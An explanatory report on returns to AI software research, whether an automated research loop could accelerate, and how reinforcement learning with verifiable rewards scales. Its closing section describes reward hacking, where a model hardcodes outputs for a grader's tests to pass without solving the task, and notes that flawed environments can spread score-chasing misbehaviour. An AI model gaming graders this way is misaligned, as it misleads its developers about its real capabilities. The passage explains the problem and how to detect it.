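The standard way to describe rising difficulty is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is:

software growth rate = constant × (research input)^λ × (software level)^(−β)

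The growth rate is the percentage by which software efficiency improves each year. The software level is how efficient the software is compared with its efficiency at some starting date. Research input combines labor and compute, for example with a Cobb-Douglas function.

The exponent λ again represents the loss from doing more research in parallel, but here it applies to compute as well as labor. If λ is 0.6, twice as much research makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

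The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same amount of research produces half the percentage gain per year once software is four times as efficient.

The returns to software R&D, r, are λ/β, or 1.2 in this example. Each doubling of all the research effort so far produces about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. Researchers can estimate r from data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. This works when both have grown steadily, because the extra research must then be just enough to offset the extra difficulty of finding improvements.

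In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used the equation to argue that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy. Research input in the United States grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. Their own central estimate was about 0.32.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found that the evidence for this figure is weak. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. The paper's statistical test couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity.

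Software seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all of the research labor and a company's supply of chips stays fixed. If the company doubles its software efficiency, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labor grows in proportion to software. Compute for experiments doesn't grow at all. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, research input is then proportional to software^α, where α is labor's share (the labor exponent, such as Greenblatt's 0.55). Putting this into the growth equation gives:

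software growth rate = constant × (software level)^(λα − β)

Better software speeds up its own growth if λα is greater than β and slows it if λα is smaller. Dividing both sides by β shows that growth accelerates when r multiplied by labor's share is greater than 1.

With an r of 1.2, the loop accelerates if labor is the only input, but fades if labor's share is 0.55. The table shows what this means for a company whose first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5:

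| Labor's share | r needed for acceleration | Time for the tenth doubling, if r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (labor is the only input) | 1 | 1.6 months |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 8.7 months |
| One third | 3 | 19.5 months |

Each of these companies makes its software about a thousand times as efficient, but the third company takes about four times as long as the first to do so.

This condition applies only when compute is fixed. If compute keeps growing, a loop that would fade with fixed compute can still make progress much faster. Suppose compute triples every year, labor's share is 0.55 and r is 1.2. With a fixed number of human researchers, software efficiency would eventually grow 1.8-fold a year. If AI did all the labor, and the number of AI workers grew in step with software efficiency, growth would speed up but eventually level off at 5.7-fold a year.

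The condition also assumes labor's share stays the same. If labor and compute are complements, that share shrinks toward zero as AI labor grows while compute stays fixed, so the loop eventually fades no matter how high r is.

### How fast software has improved

To estimate r for AI, researchers need to know how fast AI software improves. Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given capability fell about threefold a year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the sixfold figure from the start of this report, and another of the paper's methods gives 20-fold. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

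The range is wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, especially for the stages after pretraining. Some of the statistical methods also wrongly assume that every company has equally good software at any given time.

Estimates are higher still for how quickly companies match a capability that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The method tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, so if the first model to reach a level was inefficient, later ones look like a huge improvement. A commenter on the paper argued that two inefficient first models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result.

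Epoch AI gives an extreme example of this problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap mostly reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a month of progress across the field. If the field did improve fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

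Anthropic's figures suggest that frontier progress has been fast too. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and Kaplan said public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

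Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is plausible, but small training runs don't show that research labor produced the better algorithms, because Anthropic's R&D compute was also growing quickly and its researchers could run many more experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

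### Why estimates of r disagree

The most detailed estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts with computer vision, the field with the best data, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then adjusts this figure to describe a company that has automated its AI research but has stopped adding chips:

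| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI workers more capable, not just more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining also count | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't use larger hardware to find new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Companies use up some of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

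The final figure already includes labor's share, so the threshold for acceleration is 1, not 1.8. Forethought considers values from 0.4 to 3.6 possible and estimates about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first.

Several of the adjustments are largely guesses. The first doubles the estimate because small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6 and the loop would fade. Some such adjustment is reasonable, though, since a company would rather have a thousand excellent researchers than a thousand poor ones.

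Ho and Whitfill disagree most with Forethought about what happens when compute stops growing. They first estimated r from the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. The central estimates were all above 1, with very wide margins of error. They then estimated an r of about 0.96 for OpenAI, using the growth in its staff and compute and a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency.

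None of these estimates accounts for the lower returns a company gets when its labor grows but its compute does not. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, which leaves one third for labor. Multiplying the estimates by one third puts them all below 1, and the OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.32.

Forethought reduces its figure by only a quarter at the same step, from 4 to 3. One reason is that software kept improving even though companies couldn't run more frontier-size experiments. If Forethought had divided by three instead, its final estimate would have been about 0.5.

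The other major disagreement is over the rate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate uses the old threefold figure, which now looks low. The table below uses their figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, but varies the rate of software progress and labor's share. Each entry is r multiplied by labor's share, so the loop accelerates at fixed compute if it is above 1:

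| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Labor's share is one third | Labor's share is 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 6-fold | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 10-fold | 0.67 | 1.20 |

Only one of the six cases passes the threshold, and it requires both fast progress and a large labor share. If labor's share is one third, software efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold a year to pass. Forethought's adjustments for more capable workers, fixed hardware and the loss of easy improvements largely offset each other, and together they would lower each entry by about a fifth.

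The table may still be too pessimistic, because its measure of research input leaves out work done outside OpenAI. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Including it would lower the growth rate of total research input and so raise r.

More fundamentally, the equation was designed for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether it would still hold if research labor grew a thousandfold in a few years. On current evidence, the loop seems somewhat more likely to fade than to accelerate at fixed compute, but the estimates are too rough to rule out either.

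### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even these estimates of r are too high if software progress depends on training runs getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they could explain to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs grow. A company could therefore measure large gains in efficiency for years after a discovery just because it was training larger models.

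*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that discovers the design at the smaller scale and later trains at the larger one will measure a fourfold gain, but it would have gained only a factor of 1.1 if its compute had not grown.

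This would help explain a puzzle about the measured rates. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes in the algorithms alone could account for such a large difference.

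The better balance between model size and data also came from correcting an error. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this error as the one important mistake in how researchers set up Transformers, which they didn't fix until 2022. A company can fix a mistake like this only once, so the gain from fixing it would be a poor guide to how much improvement AI researchers could find in the future.

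However, Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ operations in their experiments and extrapolated the results to 10²³. The pattern could change over such a large range. Even with this extrapolation, the changes they studied explain a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year, much less than most estimates of total software progress. Something else must account for the rest, unless those estimates are far too high.

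Davidson accepts that algorithms of this kind inflate r, but argues that the effect is small if companies measure progress over short periods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, and the estimate of r falls by about a quarter.

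The difference is modest because both years' methods already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over older designs doesn't count as new progress in 2026. The problem is much worse when the comparison covers a decade, because the comparison then combines the benefit of an early discovery with that of a huge increase in training compute.

Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and wants them to publish how their new methods perform at the old scale. Public estimates of software progress use other methods, so the size of their bias is unclear. Forethought's estimate of r already includes a large reduction for this problem, from 3 to 1.7. The reduction is based on two measures of progress in image recognition. Training efficiency doubled every nine months by Epoch AI's measure, but only every 16 months by OpenAI's, which held performance fixed. Reducing r again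 for the same reason would partly count the problem twice.

Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the objection for the most recent models. If some frontier models still use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, larger training runs probably aren't the main reason they are better. The objection therefore seems like a good reason to lower r somewhat, but the relative contributions of labor and compute probably matter more.

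### Better data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that algorithms don't. Companies used to train on largely unprocessed web text. They now filter and rebalance it, pay experts to write new material, and use models to generate text and tasks aimed at specific skills. Epoch AI argues that these improvements may account for most software progress, so the common term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. It cites the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, but admits that the figures don't fully fit its argument. Some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output.

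Progress from better data can depend on compute, because one of the most effective ways to improve data is to use the output of a stronger model, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if you leave out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

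Distillation is therefore much more useful for catching up than at the frontier. The company with the best model can use distillation to make smaller models cheaper, but it has no stronger model to learn from. This is another reason not to use the 16-fold to 60-fold catch-up rates to estimate r for a leading company. Generating and testing new data also takes chips, which the company could otherwise use for experiments.

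Ho and Whitfill say they might consider runaway software progress less likely if most past gains turned out to come from better data. They propose testing this with experiments, because existing studies can't control which data and algorithms a model used. Researchers could train models on old and new data, using both old and new algorithms with each, and repeat the test at several scales.

But preparing data also takes a lot of labor, and AI can do much of it. Agents can find errors in a dataset, write practice problems, and build the environments in which models learn to use software. Epoch AI suggests that better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough to sustain an accelerating loop, though it doesn't know how likely this is. Better environments could also remove the need for a stronger teacher, since a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)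 learns from its own successful attempts. The company training the model then needs enough compute for all the attempts, including failed ones.

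## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turn compute into capability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes a lot of compute because the model attempts each task many times and each attempt produces only a pass or a fail. On most published curves, scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows tenfold, and some curves then level off.

### One training step

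DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented example, because DeepSeek trained it from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each training step goes like this:

1. DeepSeek picks 32 problems with answers that a program can check, such as math questions or coding exercises.
2. The model attempts each problem 16 times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
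3. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, it runs a set of tests.
4. Training compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.

The comparison uses a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

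If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model than a common one. (DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for following a fixed format, which this example leaves out.)

GRPO raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt, so a correct step in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. Over many attempts, though, good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so they become more likely. Other parts of the formula limit how far the model can change in one update or drift from an earlier version of itself.

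DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, a math competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody showed it how to reason, but its attempts grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the run took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Each attempt therefore took a little over a minute of chip time on average.

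### Why the reward signal is expensive

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is easy to guess. For a pass rate p, the average is:

bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

GRPO also needs rewards to vary within each group. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, and the group has no effect on the model.

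| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | Almost none |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

Very easy problems waste as much compute as very hard ones, since a 99% pass rate gives as little training signal as a 1% pass rate. The best problems are those the model solves about half the time, but they become too easy as it improves, so the company needs a steady supply of harder ones.

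DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts could have produced at most 5.3 million bits of pass-or-fail information, which is less than a megabyte. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. But DeepSeek gained 62 points on AIME with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, so a bit about whether an answer is right must be far more useful than a bit about the next word of a web page.

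Companies can reduce the waste. Khatri and colleagues left groups of attempts with identical rewards out of the update, and permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes improved results. But the company still has to use compute to generate all 16 attempts before a program can find that they all failed.

Longer tasks make each result more expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts from one day of a training run. The median attempt took 7 minutes for math and science problems, 34 minutes for competitive coding and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. At a 1% pass rate, a model would need about 155 hours of attempts, run in parallel or one after another, for each success at software engineering. (An attempt doesn't keep a chip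 busy the whole time, since the model sometimes waits for other programs.)

Chips also work less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because generating text uses less of their capacity than processing existing text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the middle of each range, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that companies also use compute for AI graders, when a simple program can't check the answer, and for monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

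### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how results improve with more reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the pass rate on held-out math problems follows an S-curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

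Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is 24% after 1,000 chip-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. Each of these tenfold increases in compute adds 16 points, but the next, to a million chip-hours, adds less than 4.

The largest run used 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it accurately predicted the second half. They also tested which design choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster:

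| Design choice | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling. It overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems per update | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different formula for turning advantages into updates | Higher ceiling |
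| Generating attempts and updating the model side by side | Similar ceiling, much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

Whether a change raises the ceiling or mainly affects speed depends on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed, even those with the old update formula or the less precise arithmetic. The more precise arithmetic helped again when the team tried a larger model.

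Still, researchers can clearly improve the returns to reinforcement learning, and agents could help them, but the agents would need compute too. The study used at least four times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run. Small tests can be misleading, because some methods that looked better in the study's short runs did worse in long ones.

### Later studies of the curves

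The ceiling may be hard to measure. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the pass rate on training tasks rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, without leveling off, and accuracy on unseen tasks also improves smoothly. The pass rate must eventually level off because it can't exceed 100%, but the middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so a company may not see the bend until it has paid for a much longer run.

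In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to almost twice the compute, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were fairly reliable for math but less so for coding and planning. This makes progress in AI research harder to forecast, because that research depends more on coding and planning than on competition math.

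The returns from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining started out better and improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math text showed the same pattern. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush also found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning in a commercial coding model.

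Shen and colleagues also found that, for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. If chess is a good guide, companies should therefore devote a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning as their total compute grows.

These studies all use the pass rate, which may be a poor measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and could not reliably predict their average scores at larger scales. When they instead rated the agents as chess players are rated, by how often each beat the others' scores, they could predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. But in one game, the best model size departed from the overall trend for part of the range, and the team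 argues that not every task will have a predictable curve. Their agents were not language models, so this is only indirect evidence about RLVR.

### Ord's calculation

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows the AIME score rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with inference compute, which the model uses to think for longer about each problem. Both charts cover a hundredfold increase in compute.

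More thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times the compute. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

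Ord's figure is slightly too high if the scores are exact. The first chart implies about 4,300 times the compute, and the later one implies about 7,400 times. This makes little difference to the argument.

He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much inference compute to get the same benefit as one of these steps. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, so the same benefit would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

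Ord concludes that companies will have to rely on longer thinking instead, which they pay for every time someone uses the model. In his updated version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he does allow for "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

### How well the calculation holds up

The main objection in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is that the data are thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. His updated version partly answers the objection by including a labelled chart that confirms the hundredfold range. But the training curves still come from one company and one math competition.

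A better objection is that the slope can change. Epoch AI points out that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. The comparison comes from much smaller runs than o3's, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could do the same. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of its costs.

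The figure of a million is even less reliable, because it compounds the uncertainty in several rough comparisons. One of the two estimates linking inference to pretraining comes from board games. The calculation also treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate ways to improve a model, but Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective.

Longer thinking may not stay expensive either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, another model needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Meta also found that when it penalized long thinking during training, Muse Spark learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. The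 model then began to think for longer again and scored higher, so longer reasoning still helped.

Ord was probably right about how inefficient the early training runs were, but their slopes are a weak guide to how much further companies could go with better methods.

### The one-time gain

Ord's other point has held up better. Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale at first only because companies used so little of it. Suppose its compute starts at 1% of the pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step, while pretraining stays the same:

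| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Share of training compute | Increase in total training compute at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | |
| 10% | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 99% | 9.2 times |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles total training compute, but the next makes the total 50 times as large. By then, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

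Some companies reached the middle of this table in 2025. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that growth in reinforcement learning was producing major gains in capability. A month later, the coding company Cursor released a model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pretrained base. Post-training used more compute than pretraining, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026).

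No reliable public figure exists for reinforcement learning's share of training compute in the largest models of late 2026. The closest is a SemiAnalysis estimate, shown by Lambert, of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide all their compute. In that estimate, the share for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The latest figures are projections, and they include experiments and models that the companies never release. Some companies now also train several specialist models and merge them into one, which makes it harder to say how much training a single model received.

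If the estimate is roughly right, the one-time gain from raising the share of compute used for this kind of training is nearly over. The share grew elevenfold in under three years, but it can't double from 55%. The two companies' total compute tripled or quadrupled each year, so their compute for this kind of training must have grown tenfold about every 12 to 14 months. With a constant share, a tenfold increase would take 20 to 25 months.

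This would be a marked slowdown in one source of progress, but better methods could make up for it. To keep the old pace, companies would have to make reinforcement learning about 2.4 times as efficient each year, on top of the improvements they already make.

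## Are the returns to reinforcement learning running out?

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns, but it isn't close to exhausted. Training a model for longer on the same tasks helps less and less, and rarely teaches it to solve problems it never solved before. Companies can get around both limits with better tasks, better graders and better pretrained models. Reinforcement learning is less effective at improving work that a program can't check, which includes much of AI research.

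### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

A model has to produce a successful attempt before training can reinforce it. RLVR may therefore only make a model more likely to find answers that it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem:

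pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
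| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on math, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

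One possible explanation for the base models' advantage is that they sometimes guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, trained models did better than base models at every k. But Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably explains only some of the base models' advantage.

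The dispute also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The base model could in principle do the task too, but running 38,000 attempts and finding the one that worked would be too expensive.

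### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that it did, finding that after longer training a model had abilities that its base model lacked. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, the earlier version that training keeps the model close to.

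Later results are mixed. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained to find and use information over many steps. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. This suggests that training gave the agent new abilities, but sixteen attempts may be too few to tell, since the base models in the earlier study often needed dozens or hundreds to catch up.

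*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports the opposite. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model couldn't, so the team canceled a planned longer run. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the team had not tried ProRL's recipe.

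*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a model's answers change after reinforcement learning. The training had raised a small model's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

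The base model could evidently do most of the writing, but it didn't make some of the important choices. Raising the probability of its most likely answers brought no consistent gain on these problems, so training did more than make those answers more likely.

Studies of how models combine skills help to explain the conflicting results. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned to reach a target number by combining other numbers, and could then solve larger problems with structures they hadn't seen in training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if it had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the training achieved nothing, even though the model could already solve each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on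 math problems usually scored near zero on problems that required a different strategy.

The evidence in 2026 therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can extend and combine skills that a model already has to some degree, which may amount to a new ability on long tasks. It is much worse at discovering a strategy that the model never tries. Companies can get around this by using a few worked examples or a stronger pretrained model to provide the first successes for training to reinforce. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model also expands what a smaller one can solve, but this doesn't help a company at the frontier.

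### The supply of training tasks

To use RLVR, a company needs tasks, a grader for each one, and often an environment, such as a copy of a codebase or a simulated office computer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 333,000 problems, counting repeats. If every one had been new and cost $100 to write and check, they would have cost $33 million. The compute cost only about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek could use existing math and coding problems, but there is no comparable stock of long, realistic tasks from office work or AI research.

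Tasks also become too easy as models improve, so companies keep needing harder ones. One way to make them is to combine problems. For example, a combined problem could ask how many primes there are below 50, and then how many diagonals a polygon with that many sides has. The model has to find 15 before it can find 90, and a program only needs to check the last number. If a model solves each of six problems 90% of the time, it solves a chain of all six about 53% of the time, which is close to the ideal difficulty for training.

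*Composition-RL* (2026) tested this approach by training models on pairs of existing problems. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. Scores on standard tests also improved. The method takes little effort because the original problems already have answers, but it mostly creates longer versions of familiar work. Companies still have to build new tasks to teach their models a new kind of work.

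### When the grader is wrong

Each new task also needs a reliable grader. Suppose a coding task has five tests, and a model writes a program that recognizes those five inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program passes without solving the problem, and training then makes the model more likely to cheat in the same way.

A flaw like this does the most damage on hard tasks. If a model solves a task honestly in 50% of attempts and cheats in 2%, cheating accounts for about 4% of its successes. If it solves a harder task honestly in only 1% of attempts and still cheats in 2%, cheating accounts for two thirds of its successes. As models improve, companies need harder tasks, so they also need better graders.

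Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December post. A single flaw in how one environment rewards a model can make the model more inclined to chase scores and misbehave in other ways. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved broken environments. Such flaws can therefore do more than waste compute, since the bad habits they teach may spread to other work.

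Agents could do much of the work of finding these flaws. They can write extra tests, try to cheat a grader before training starts, and read successful attempts for signs of cheating. A company whose staff build and check environments twice as fast can make twice as many, or make better ones, without many more chips. This is one of the clearest ways higher researcher productivity could offset falling returns.

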